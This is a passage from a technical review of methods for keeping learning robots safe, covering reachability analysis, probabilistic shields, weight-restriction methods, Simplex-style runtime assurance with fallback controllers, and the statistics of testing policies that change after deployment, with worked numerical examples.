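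The sets are reliable only if the stated range covers the disturbances the robot actually meets. In the braking example, engineers might assume that braking lies between 0.5 and 2 m/s². A robot moving at 1 m/s could then need anywhere from 0.25 m to 1 m to stop. The person is 0.8 m away, so the check rejects that speed. The highest acceptable speed is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.89 m/s. If the engineers could rely on 2 m/s², it would be 1.79 m/s. Assuming the wider range protects the person on the slippery floor but halves the permitted speed on a dry one. If a floor allowed only 0.3 m/s², the robot could still hit the person.

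Other road users are harder to model than a floor, because nobody knows what they will do next. If the analysis allows for every movement they could make, their reachable sets fill the road. Krasowski describes an urban intersection where the only action the software can verify as safe is to stand still. Computing time also limits the analysis. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, reachability and barrier methods generally need either a model of the robot or a set of states already known to be safe.

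### Shields

A *shield* is a safety filter that chooses among a finite number of actions, using rules written in formal logic. A rule might be "never enter an occupied cell" or "do not release the object before it is on the table". Software translates the rule into a small state machine that detects violations, combines it with a model of the environment, and blocks actions that are too risky.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the following test. In state s, the shield allows action a if

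P_max(no violation in the next H steps | s, a) ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is the acceptable risk and P_max assumes that the robot makes the safest possible choices afterwards. If no action passes, the shield allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one, so the robot may then exceed the limit.

The calculation requires the probability of each outcome, which engineers rarely know exactly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with an interval estimated from data, and their shield assumes the worst values within it. The shield gives the robot a risk budget at the start and allows an action only if the worst-case expected budget after it is no larger than the budget before it. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action may lead either to a state that needs 30% or to one that needs 1%. If the chance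 of the first state is at most 10%, the expected need is at most 3.9%, and the shield allows the action. If the chance could be as high as 20%, the worst-case need rises to 6.8%, and the shield blocks the action.

The researchers proved that every policy restricted by the shield keeps the risk of a violation below the chosen limit, as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals. In small simulated problems with scarce data, shields based on single best estimates of the probabilities often let the risk exceed the limit, while those based on intervals kept it below. With very few data, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The researchers collected up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is practical in a simulator but not on a robot working near people.

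| Guarantee | What it limits | Effect of retraining the policy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | The mean over many runs | The new policy needs a new estimate | A few very bad runs fit within the average |
| Barrier function | Each command | None, if the filter checks every command | The real robot responds differently from the model |
| Reachable set, checked during operation | Each planned movement | None, if the software checks every plan | A disturbance exceeds the assumed range |
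| Shield | Each choice of action | None, if the policy obeys the shield | The true probabilities lie outside the assumed ones |

### SafeAdapt: limiting the weights

A filter may hide the fact that the policy behind it has become unsafe. *SafeAdapt*, published in April 2026, describes a method that restricts the policy's weights instead, so that the policy needs no filter on its original task. It has four steps:

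1. Engineers write a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step.
2. Software lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, and checks that the trained policy chooses a safe action in all of them.
3. It calculates how far each weight can move up or down such that every combination of these movements leaves the policy safe in all the listed states. The permitted ranges form a box around the original weights, and the software looks for the largest such box.
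4. The policy retrains on the new task by any method that adjusts weights in small steps. After each step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

For example, if a weight started at 0.40 and was allowed to move by at most 0.05, and an update raised it to 0.52, the software would set it to 0.45. Elastic weight consolidation would only penalise the move to 0.52, and a strong enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

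The third step has to cover infinitely many combinations of weights. To do this, the software passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, which gives a lower bound on the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. This probability must exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If M is 3, the threshold is three quarters. In a state with three safe actions, at least one of them then has a probability above one quarter, while the unsafe actions together have less than one quarter, so the most probable action is safe.

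The theorem states that every policy in the box, including the intermediate policies during retraining, chooses a safe action in every listed state of the original task. It requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in each listed state, and an original policy that passes the test in the third step. The robot must also take the most probable action every time, because a policy that picks at random could still select an unsafe one.

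The researchers tested the method on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake, a player must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. After retraining the policies on the new layout, the researchers tested them again on the old one.

| Retraining method | Listed states with a safe choice | Runs without a fall | Reward on the old layout |
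|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

Without a restriction, the policy was still safe in 88% of the listed states, but it fell in nine runs out of ten because one wrong choice on its usual path is enough to cause a fall. All three methods learned to reach the goal on the new layout every time.

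In the second game the player collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every choice on the old task safe, but the reward there fell by about half, from 1.96 to 0.91. It did as well on the new task as unrestricted retraining. When the Frozen Lake grid was enlarged to eight by eight, the restriction made results on the new layout somewhat worse. The calculated ranges also become less precise in deeper networks, which makes the box smaller than it needs to be.

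### What the old guarantee says about a new task

SafeAdapt does not guarantee safety on the new task. While the Frozen Lake player was learning the new layout, only the reward discouraged it from stepping into the new holes. The policy also received a marker showing which layout it was in, so the theorem limited its choices only when the marker indicated the old one. A robot that drives onto a wet floor normally receives no such marker.

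A change in the world can also make the original labels wrong. On a dry floor, a robot 0.8 m from a person can keep moving at 1 m/s for another moment and still stop in time, but on the slippery floor the same action makes a collision unavoidable. The theorem would still hold for the dry floor, but a policy whose weights had stayed within the box would keep choosing that action on the slippery one.

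If engineers know about the new hazard, they can relabel the actions and compute a new box before retraining. This suits fleet learning, but it helps much less when a single robot encounters the hazard mid-task.

The method is also far from handling the policies of real robots. Frozen Lake has 16 squares, so software can list every dangerous situation. The adaptation module of Kumar and colleagues receives about 2,100 continuously variable numbers, which represent half a second of joint readings and commands. For a robot with fixed weights and a memory, the list would have to cover histories as well as positions.

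### Updating the model during operation

Most of these guarantees fail when the model is wrong, so several groups revise the model while the robot works. Rai, Meier and Shih (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, did this for reachable sets. These sets are slow to compute, so engineers often compute them in advance and have to assume that they know the robot's dynamics perfectly. Rai and colleagues start with a cautious set and revise it as the robot gathers information. They report that three-link arms and quadrotors using the method avoided obstacles, even with noise that the model did not include.

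The mobile robot could use the same idea. It would first assume braking of 0.5 m/s², which limits its speed to 0.89 m/s at a distance of 0.8 m. If repeated stops in an empty aisle showed it could rely on 1.5 m/s², the limit would rise to 1.55 m/s. An error in the early estimates would mostly make the robot too slow.

Brorholt and colleagues apply the idea to shields. Their software counts the outcomes of each action, estimates intervals from the counts and recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield blocks most actions at first and fewer as the intervals narrow.

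The tests used five simulated problems with 202 to 2,000 states, and each test was repeated 100 times. In one problem, the player collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs without a shield and in 3.9% with the cautious adaptive shield, but the reward fell from about 30 to about 8 with the shield. In an aircraft problem, 8.3% of runs were unsafe although the shield's risk limit was 5%, because the software often found no action that met the limit and had to use the safest one available. The cautious shield also kept the aircraft on a familiar route when a less explored one might have been safer.

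How far ahead the shield checked also mattered. In another problem, the player chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. 40.1% of runs were unsafe when the shield checked 75 or fewer steps ahead, and none were when it checked 100.

A cautious shield prevents the robot from trying actions it has too little information about, so the intervals for those actions never narrow. Brorholt and colleagues therefore choose 5% of the actions during training at random, without the shield. In two of the five problems, the player missed better routes if it explored only permitted actions. This solution is reasonable in a simulation, but a physical robot near a person would need some other protection for each random movement.

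### When nobody foresaw the change

The main objection to all these methods is that a robot most needs a guarantee after an unexpected change, which is when the assumptions are least likely to hold. Defenders can reply that a model may include an estimate of its own uncertainty. If its predictions about the floor become less certain, the software can widen its bounds, and the filter will then make the robot move more slowly and cautiously. The system only has to detect that its predictions have become less reliable, without identifying what happened.

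This reply is sound for uncertainty that the software can measure, but bounds do not widen automatically when conditions change. Suppose a robot has crossed a patch of floor 1,000 times and slipped ten times. Someone then spills oil, and the chance of slipping rises to 30%. After another 50 crossings with 15 slips, the combined record has 25 slips in 1,050 crossings, or 2.4%. A standard 95% interval extends to only about 7%, so a shield would treat the floor as much safer than it is. If the software discards the old record, the last 50 crossings give an interval from 11% to 49%, which contains the true value and is wide enough for the shield to block the crossing.

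Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the environment does not change. A robot in a real workplace would need a reliable alarm to decide when to discard old data. Such an alarm is difficult to build. For example, the main prediction error of Domberg and Schildbach's model car hardly changed when the socks made the car slide.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield for systems whose hidden properties change. The shield predicts where each action would lead and looks for one that keeps the next state safe with a probability above 1 − δ. If it finds none, it takes the action with the greatest predicted distance from a hazard, and the probability bound no longer applies. Even when the bound applies, a δ of 1% would be high for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, because it would permit an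 average of six unsafe steps a minute. The method's overall theorem limits the average rate of safety cost, so it has the same gap as other limits on averages.

Wider bounds can also come too late. If the mobile robot detects that the floor is slippery when it is 0.8 m from the person and moving at 1 m/s, no command can prevent the collision. The bounds therefore have to be wide before the robot gets close, but its measurements on the dry floor behind it are no evidence about the wet floor ahead. A speed limit based on the worst floor the engineers are willing to assume would work without any alarm, but the robot would have to approach people at about half the speed even on dry floors.

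## Experiments with robots that learn behind a safety filter

Runtime assurance means checking a controller while the machine is working and overriding it when it is about to do something dangerous. The controller may be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) apply the same arrangement to learned controllers. The safety system does not depend on how the pilot or the learned controller makes decisions, so engineers need not verify it again each time the controller changes.

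### The Simplex design

Simplex, which dates from the 1990s, is the classic form of runtime assurance. It combines an unverified controller, here the learned policy, with a monitor, a switch and a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and more trusted. Many times a second, they go through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the action would take the robot, then simulates the fallback controller taking over from there.
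3. If the fallback controller could still reach a safe state without breaking a limit on the way, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the switch gives control to the fallback controller immediately.
4. The policy gets control back once the robot meets a release condition, such as having a clear path again.

The mobile robot from the earlier example moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.25 m to stop on a dry floor. A person is now standing 0.4 m ahead. The policy proposes to continue for a tenth of a second, which would leave 0.3 m, and the monitor allows it. The policy then proposes the same action again, but this would leave only 0.2 m, less than the robot needs to stop, so the fallback controller brakes and the robot stops 5 cm from the person. A real design would add a larger margin.

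Designs differ most in what happens after the fallback controller takes over. In traditional Simplex, it stays in charge permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version returns control to the learned policy and retrains it. If control returns too readily, a robot near a limit may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears its motors. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft's course is clear of the ground.

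The learner must not be able to change the monitor, the switch or the fallback controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the original design, in which engineers certify the fallback controller and the switching logic in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. If that controller fails to produce an acceptable new plan, the robot can follow the last plan that passed the checks. The monitor and its model of the robot then have to be right, because nothing else checks the plans.

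### Recovery policies on a legged robot and an arm

A walking robot that trains on hardware can damage itself by falling. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot by limiting how much its policy could change and adding a fallback.

The researchers froze the policy they had trained in simulation, then trained only a small correction added to each layer of the network. If W is a layer's table of weights, the corrected layer uses W + BA, where B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. A 256 × 256 layer has 65,536 weights, but its correction has only 512 adjustable numbers. B starts at zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it did before the correction was added.

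The fallback is a *recovery policy*, which takes over when the software predicts that the robot's body will tilt too far. The team trained it in simulation, with varying loads, friction and pushes, to bring the robot back to standing from a wide range of positions. They used the same recovery policy whether the robot was learning to trot or to jump.

The researchers counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during training and averaged them over four runs. Retraining all the weights without protection caused 14.25 failures for trotting and 69 for jumping. The recovery policy reduced these to 7.5 and 17.5, and using both the recovery policy and the small corrections reduced them to 0 and 2. The paper's text mentions a zero-failure rate, which does not match the 2 failures for jumping. It is unclear whether the counts come from the real robot or from simulation. The team did not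 test the small corrections without the recovery policy, so the recovery policy's contribution to the final result is unknown.

In the clearest hardware result, an hour of training for the jump raised the average reward from −19 to −7. With the same protection but all the weights retrained, the reward levelled off near −15. The robot worked on flat ground, and a motion-capture system supplied its position and speed.

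In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a recovery policy on a Franka robot arm, with a monitor that was also learned. The monitor is a world model that predicts the next few steps, and the recovery policy chooses the action if the predicted risk is too high. Both stay frozen while the task policy learns, so its training cannot weaken them.

The monitor's only real examples of failure came from people steering the arm by remote control into failures they expected, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. The demonstrations for each task took 30 to 60 minutes in total. The arm then practised three tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Failures that needed human help fell by 73.1% compared with the same training without protection.

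### Learning on board in a forest

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes CogRun, a system closer to the classic Simplex design. CogRun let a four-legged robot learn on a forest path using only its on-board computer. The learner ran on the graphics processor and issued 20 commands a second. The fallback controller, which had no learned parts, ran on the main processor at 200 commands a second, so a slow learning step should not delay it.

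The fallback controller combined a route planner with a controller based on the robot's physics. It took over when the robot came within 1.2 m of an obstacle or its body height left the range from 15 to 45 cm, and it returned control once the robot was back within those limits. Because the switch responds to the robot's current state rather than a predicted one, the limits must leave enough room to recover. The learner also recorded the fallback controller's actions and mixed them into its own commands, giving them more weight as the robot approached a limit.

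The team compared CogRun with three other methods for learning behind a fallback, each over 20 consecutive trips.

| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered terrain beyond its ability | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The paper misprints the last figure in the table as 118 out of 20; subtracting the failures from 20 gives 11. All four methods had a fallback controller, but the robot still failed on about half its trips with three of them. A fallback controller is therefore weak evidence of safety unless an assessor also knows when it takes over and what it can recover from.

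Cai and colleagues do not report how many takeovers there were, so the table does not show how much of CogRun's success came from the learner. After the robot's first five trips, they moved it between three kinds of forest ground, but the only evidence they give from this test is video. They tested their off-road vehicle only in simulation.

### Whether the policy itself becomes safer

A robot can stay safe behind a filter while its policy gets worse. Suppose the policy proposes driving straight at a wall and the filter steers the robot around it. The robot then reaches its goal and earns its reward. If the software credits that reward to the proposed action, the policy becomes more likely to propose driving at walls.

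Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured this effect with three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. When they trained a standard algorithm behind a filter and then removed the filter, 98.3% of the runs had a collision. A method that learned only from the actions the robots had actually carried out reduced this to 8%. When they also trained the policy to copy the filter's output in artificial near-collisions, there were no collisions in 300 runs. Small real drones flew with the resulting policies and no filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

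*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ground vehicle to examine whether a policy that keeps learning on real hardware improves or comes to depend on a safety filter's corrections. The policy chooses a nearby point to drive to, and a predictive controller calculates the path the vehicle would take. The filter then uses barrier functions to check that the path is safe and that the vehicle could remain safe at the end of it. If the path fails, the filter looks for a detour.

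Training credits each outcome to the path the vehicle actually took, and the policy learns to imitate the filter's corrections. Another network estimates how many corrections an action will lead to, because a bad position or speed now may force a correction several seconds later. As this estimate falls, training puts less weight on imitating the filter, so the policy can find better routes within the limits.

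The vehicle began with 24 human demonstrations of driving around obstacles, 12 on each side. It then learned behind the filter on two courses, one with a blocked side and one in a figure of eight. The team kept a third course, a right-angle bend with two obstacles, for a final test with frozen weights. They measured how often the filter changed the policy's decisions and how often the vehicle finished safely with the filter's corrections switched off.

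| Controller | Decisions corrected, blocked side | Safe runs, blocked side | Safe runs, figure of eight | Safe runs, new bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from demonstrations only | 4.31% | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Standard learning algorithm | 2.46% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| New method | 0.68% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Filter and predictive controller, no learned policy | – | 100% | 95% | 85% |

With the new method, the policy needed fewer corrections and succeeded more often without them, so the policy itself became safer on these courses. Learning behind a filter does not always make a policy safer. In simulation, the filter ended up correcting 37% of the decisions of a policy that had learned behind it from reward alone. Without corrections, that policy finished safely in 42% of runs, down from 70% before the training.

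In these tests, the policy still relied on the predictive controller to steer the vehicle along the path to each chosen point. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 95% and 90% on the new bend is one run. The fixed controller failed three of its 20 runs there, and in a run that the paper illustrates, it hit the second obstacle. Such a collision is consistent with the paper's safety theorem, because the theorem assumes that the controller always finds an acceptable path and that the vehicle moves almost as predicted.

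Other researchers are less concerned about a policy depending on its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter eventually performs as well as one trained to respect the safety limits. The proof assumes that the filter prevents every violation, restricts the policy no more than necessary and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter during and after training, and reports that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

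The disagreement is mainly about whether the filter will ever be absent or wrong. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the policy proposes 100 dangerous actions a day, one will get through about every ten days. If it proposes one a day, one will get through about every three years. A safer policy is therefore valuable even if nobody intends to remove the filter.

### Safety learned as part of training

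Josifovski and colleagues protected their KUKA arm mainly with a *cost critic*, a network that estimates future safety violations and guides the training. The arm had no separate fallback controller. When the safety cost was above its limit, each update only reduced the cost. When the cost was well below the limit, updates only raised the reward. In between, updates did both, and the software removed the part of each change that worked against the other.

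For training on the real arm, the team cut the permitted cost to a tenth of its value in simulation. The hard stop was still the only firm barrier, and in the grasping task collisions also triggered it.

The critic keeps learning from the same sensor readings as the policy, so a faulty sensor could mislead both. The method also assumes that the real arm stays within the range of conditions the team simulated, and Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when the arm leaves that range. A Simplex monitor with its own sensors could still stop the arm in some of these cases.

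### Hazards the sensors miss

A filter can act only on the information it receives. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on simulated robot arms and gave it the exact position of every object. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and task set. One policy was still safe in only 63.4% of its runs, up from 40.4% without the filter, and seven of its 500 runs were unsafe with the filter but had been safe without it.

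Real sensors and motors add further errors. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a filter on a real Unitree H1 humanoid cut violations of limits on joint position, speed, torque or collision distance from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The same filter eliminated violations on a Kinova arm.

A low correction rate can also be misleading. CogRun's robot learned in a forest with holes hidden under the leaves. If a monitor used the same camera as the policy and could not distinguish a covered hole from solid ground, it would make no correction, and the correction rate would stay low even as the robot walked into a hole.

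Designers can add an *integrity monitor*, which checks for missing signals, old data and implausible values. Auto GCAS does not act when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot to fly without its protection. If it acted on a wrong reading of the aircraft's attitude, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A robot with no operator would need a second fallback that uses different sensors, but even that would not protect against a hazard that none of the robot's sensors can detect.

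### Harms nobody specified

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that learns from a humanoid's camera and laser scanner. The researchers adjusted it with 157 recorded runs of a real robot. They measured safety in those runs as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre, so a robot could drop a heavy box or block a fire exit and still count as safe.

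The usual response is to specify more rules. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and wrote detailed rules for each, such as that the system must not pull up while the aircraft is refuelling in the air. Hobbs and colleagues recommend similar *interlocks* for robots, such as a ban on sudden movements while two robots are attached to each other. This works for harms that someone has thought of, but a learning robot may find ways of moving that nobody considered when writing the rules.

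Adding rules also leads to more interventions, and some rules conflict. A drone avoiding the ground may have to cross into forbidden airspace, so its designers must decide in advance which limit matters more. Unnecessary interventions can make people reject the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn off Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore set it to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

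### When stopping is dangerous

In Simplex, the fallback controller needs a safe state to aim for. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot, so its fallback controller may fly it in a circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft may move to a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues count these repeating motions as safe states too, because the machine can continue them without breaking a limit.

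A balancing robot is harder to protect because even standing still requires working sensors and motors. The recovery policy in *SLowRL* returns the robot to a standing position that people defined as safe. Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the safe region purely in simulation often failed because the simulated boundaries did not match the real ones. They trained the recovery policy to handle changes in weight and friction, but they describe no training for when the robot might need it most, with a broken leg.

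A car's fallback controller has to keep driving in moving traffic. If the nearest lay-by is 400 m ahead, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs at least 16 seconds to reach it. The monitor must predict the traffic throughout, while the mobile robot near a person needed only a half-second prediction to brake. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors. A car could keep a checked route to the roadside ready at all times, but in dense traffic there may be no such route.

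A robot lifting a person out of bed may have no safe state for part of the movement. If it freezes, the person hangs in a position that may hurt them or restrict their breathing. Lowering them is safe only if a bed or chair is underneath. Designers could require the robot to have a checked way to lower the person at every point in the lift, and not to start without one, but this would leave the policy less freedom to adapt to the person. None of the hardware experiments described here tested a lowering plan of this kind with a person's weight.

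### How far small trials reach

CogRun's robot kept its balance on all 20 of its trips, although it completed only 19. A robot with a 14% chance of falling on each trip would still make 20 trips without a fall about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a fall is below one in 1,000 per trip would take about 3,000 trips without one. In commercial aviation, the most serious failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

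The calculation also assumes that every trip tests the same policy. A learning robot's policy changes between its first trip and its twentieth, so the 20 trips are evidence about the learning process and its fallback together, not about the final policy. *SAFTER* (2026) avoids this problem by freezing each policy before testing it in 30 trials per real-world map, but its results describe a robot that no longer learns.

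The experiments were also limited to laboratory floors, obstacle courses and short forest routes, and the papers describe no trials in which a bystander unexpectedly walked into the robot's path. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents runtime assurance as a complement to testing and verification. Testing reveals failures that the designers did not foresee, and engineers can use these failures to set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes.

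## How to test a robot that will change after the test

The simplest way to test a robot is to run it many times and count the failures. For a frozen policy, testers can easily calculate from that count what failure rate they can claim. A robot that keeps learning also needs tests of how it learns and of each new version.

### What clean trials prove about a frozen policy

If a robot fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Completing n trials without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

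If robots work for n trials or hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would need 34 years and 100 machines about four months. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

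Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before sale. Robotaxi mileage records now supply some of the missing evidence after release.

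Robot arms have much shorter records. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on real arms for eight tasks, including pouring and folding boxes, and the arms succeeded in all 1,000 trials. The longest run on one task was 250 successes, which supports a failure rate below 1.2%. Their juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure, which, by the same rule, excludes only failure rates above one every 2 hours and 20 minutes.

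The rule also needs independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials can be correlated when they share an operator or a set-up.

Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, according to *Physical AI*. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the uncertainty in the measured success rate is about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and about 10 points after 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests.

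Testers can run fewer trials if they grade each one instead of recording only success or failure. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that cut hardware trials by about 45% this way. In a safety test, the grade could be the smallest distance between the robot and a person. If that distance shrinks, testers can detect a worse policy before the first collision, though the distance does not measure the collision rate.

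### What an update does to the result

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Under a strict reading, any update resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. But part of the old result can carry over if the new policy is close enough to the old one.

*Total variation*, a common measure of how close two policies are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions in the same state. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.90 in some state and the new one with 0.88, and both otherwise continue, the total variation in that state is 0.02.

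Suppose it is at most ε in every state. An appendix to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, contains the main step of the following argument:

1. Imagine running both policies from the same start with shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε at each step.
2. As long as they have agreed, both robots have passed through the same states.
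3. The chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is no more than Hε.
4. Only a run with a disagreement can end differently, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most Hε.

For a task of H = 500 steps with ε = 0.0001, Hε is 0.05, or five percentage points. A policy with 300 clean trials had a bound of 1%, so the bound for its successor is 6%. At ten actions a second, 500 steps last only 50 seconds. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, which makes Hε about 29, and a bound above 1 gives no information. The increases also add up across updates, so after 20 updates of this size the bound exceeds 1 even for the 50-second task.

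The bound is loose because it counts every disagreement as a failure, although most differences in action are harmless. It also assumes that the robot spends every step in the state where the policies differ most. An ε of 0.0001 allows very little change. If the policy's command to a joint varies randomly by about 1 degree, moving the average command by just 0.00025 degrees reaches that limit. A policy with no randomness has a total variation of 1 from its successor wherever their commands differ at all.

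The argument is still useful when an update, such as a new routine for one type of box, leaves most decisions exactly as they were. Engineers can feed the old policy's recorded runs to the new one and count the runs in which it would ever have acted differently. If they find two in 1,000, they can be 95% confident that the update adds at most about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of failure. The argument rarely applies to ordinary retraining of a neural network, because retraining slightly changes nearly every output.

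In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) derived a bound that multiplies the old failure bound instead of adding to it. If learning makes no action more than α times as likely in any state, the failure probability over T steps is at most αᵀ times the old bound. With α = 1.001 and T = 500, the factor is 1.65, so a bound of 1% becomes 1.65%. With α = 1.01, the factor is 145, and the bound is again useless because it exceeds 100%.

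This bound suits a policy that already fails very rarely, because a small failure rate stays small. But the new policy can never take an action that the old one ruled out, and a robot with a failed motor may need such an action. Like the theorem for CPO, the bound in this form also assumes that the robot's surroundings have stayed the same.

### Giving old evidence a partial weight

Assessors can also combine old and new trials by stating how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. They assumed 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter.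 The assessor then calculates the least favourable answer that any set of detailed beliefs consistent with these statements could give.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can claim with 84.4% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that confidence to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. In this example, an old winter scenario therefore counts for about an eighth as much as a new summer one, and adding more winter scenarios eventually makes almost no difference.

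The 90% figure is based on seasonal data, which showed dangerous conditions in 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. There is no comparable data for a retrained policy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, although *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a related method for new versions of a car's software. In either case, the assessor needs independent reasons to believe that the new version is no worse.

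### Testing the learning process

A robot that retrains within minutes leaves no time for hundreds of trials of each policy. Testers can keep the learning software, the released weights, the monitor and the fallback controller fixed, and treat one complete adaptation as one trial. For each trial, they restore those weights, cause a change, let the robot adapt and record what happens. The 3/n rule still applies, but here it gives an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe event per adaptation, for changes drawn from the same mix as in the tests.

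For fixed-weight adaptation, testers clear the policy's memory before each trial instead of restoring weights. For fleet learning, one trial is a full round of collecting data, retraining and sending out the new version, so running many trials is much more expensive.

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose. It is necessary even after a perfect record, because a robot can do worse when conditions change. The success rate of Lei and colleagues' policies fell from 100% to about 90% in changed surroundings and physical conditions without retraining, and was about 96% when people disturbed the robot. Useful changes to inject include extra load, weak motors, faulty sensors and people crossing the robot's path.

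Besides checking whether the robot succeeds after adapting, testers need to record the worst moment during adaptation, such as the robot's smallest distance from a person. Recovery time shows how long the robot works with a policy that is still changing. Repeating the original tasks after removing the fault shows which old skills remain. Testers should also count needless adaptations, in which the robot retrains although nothing has changed, because each one replaces a tested policy with an untested one.

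When the person crosses also matters. Suppose an adaptation lasts 20 minutes and the robot is dangerous for ten seconds of it. A single crossing at a random time would fall within those ten seconds in fewer than one run in 100. Frequent crossings at irregular times are far more likely to reveal the problem.

### A test plan for a warehouse robot

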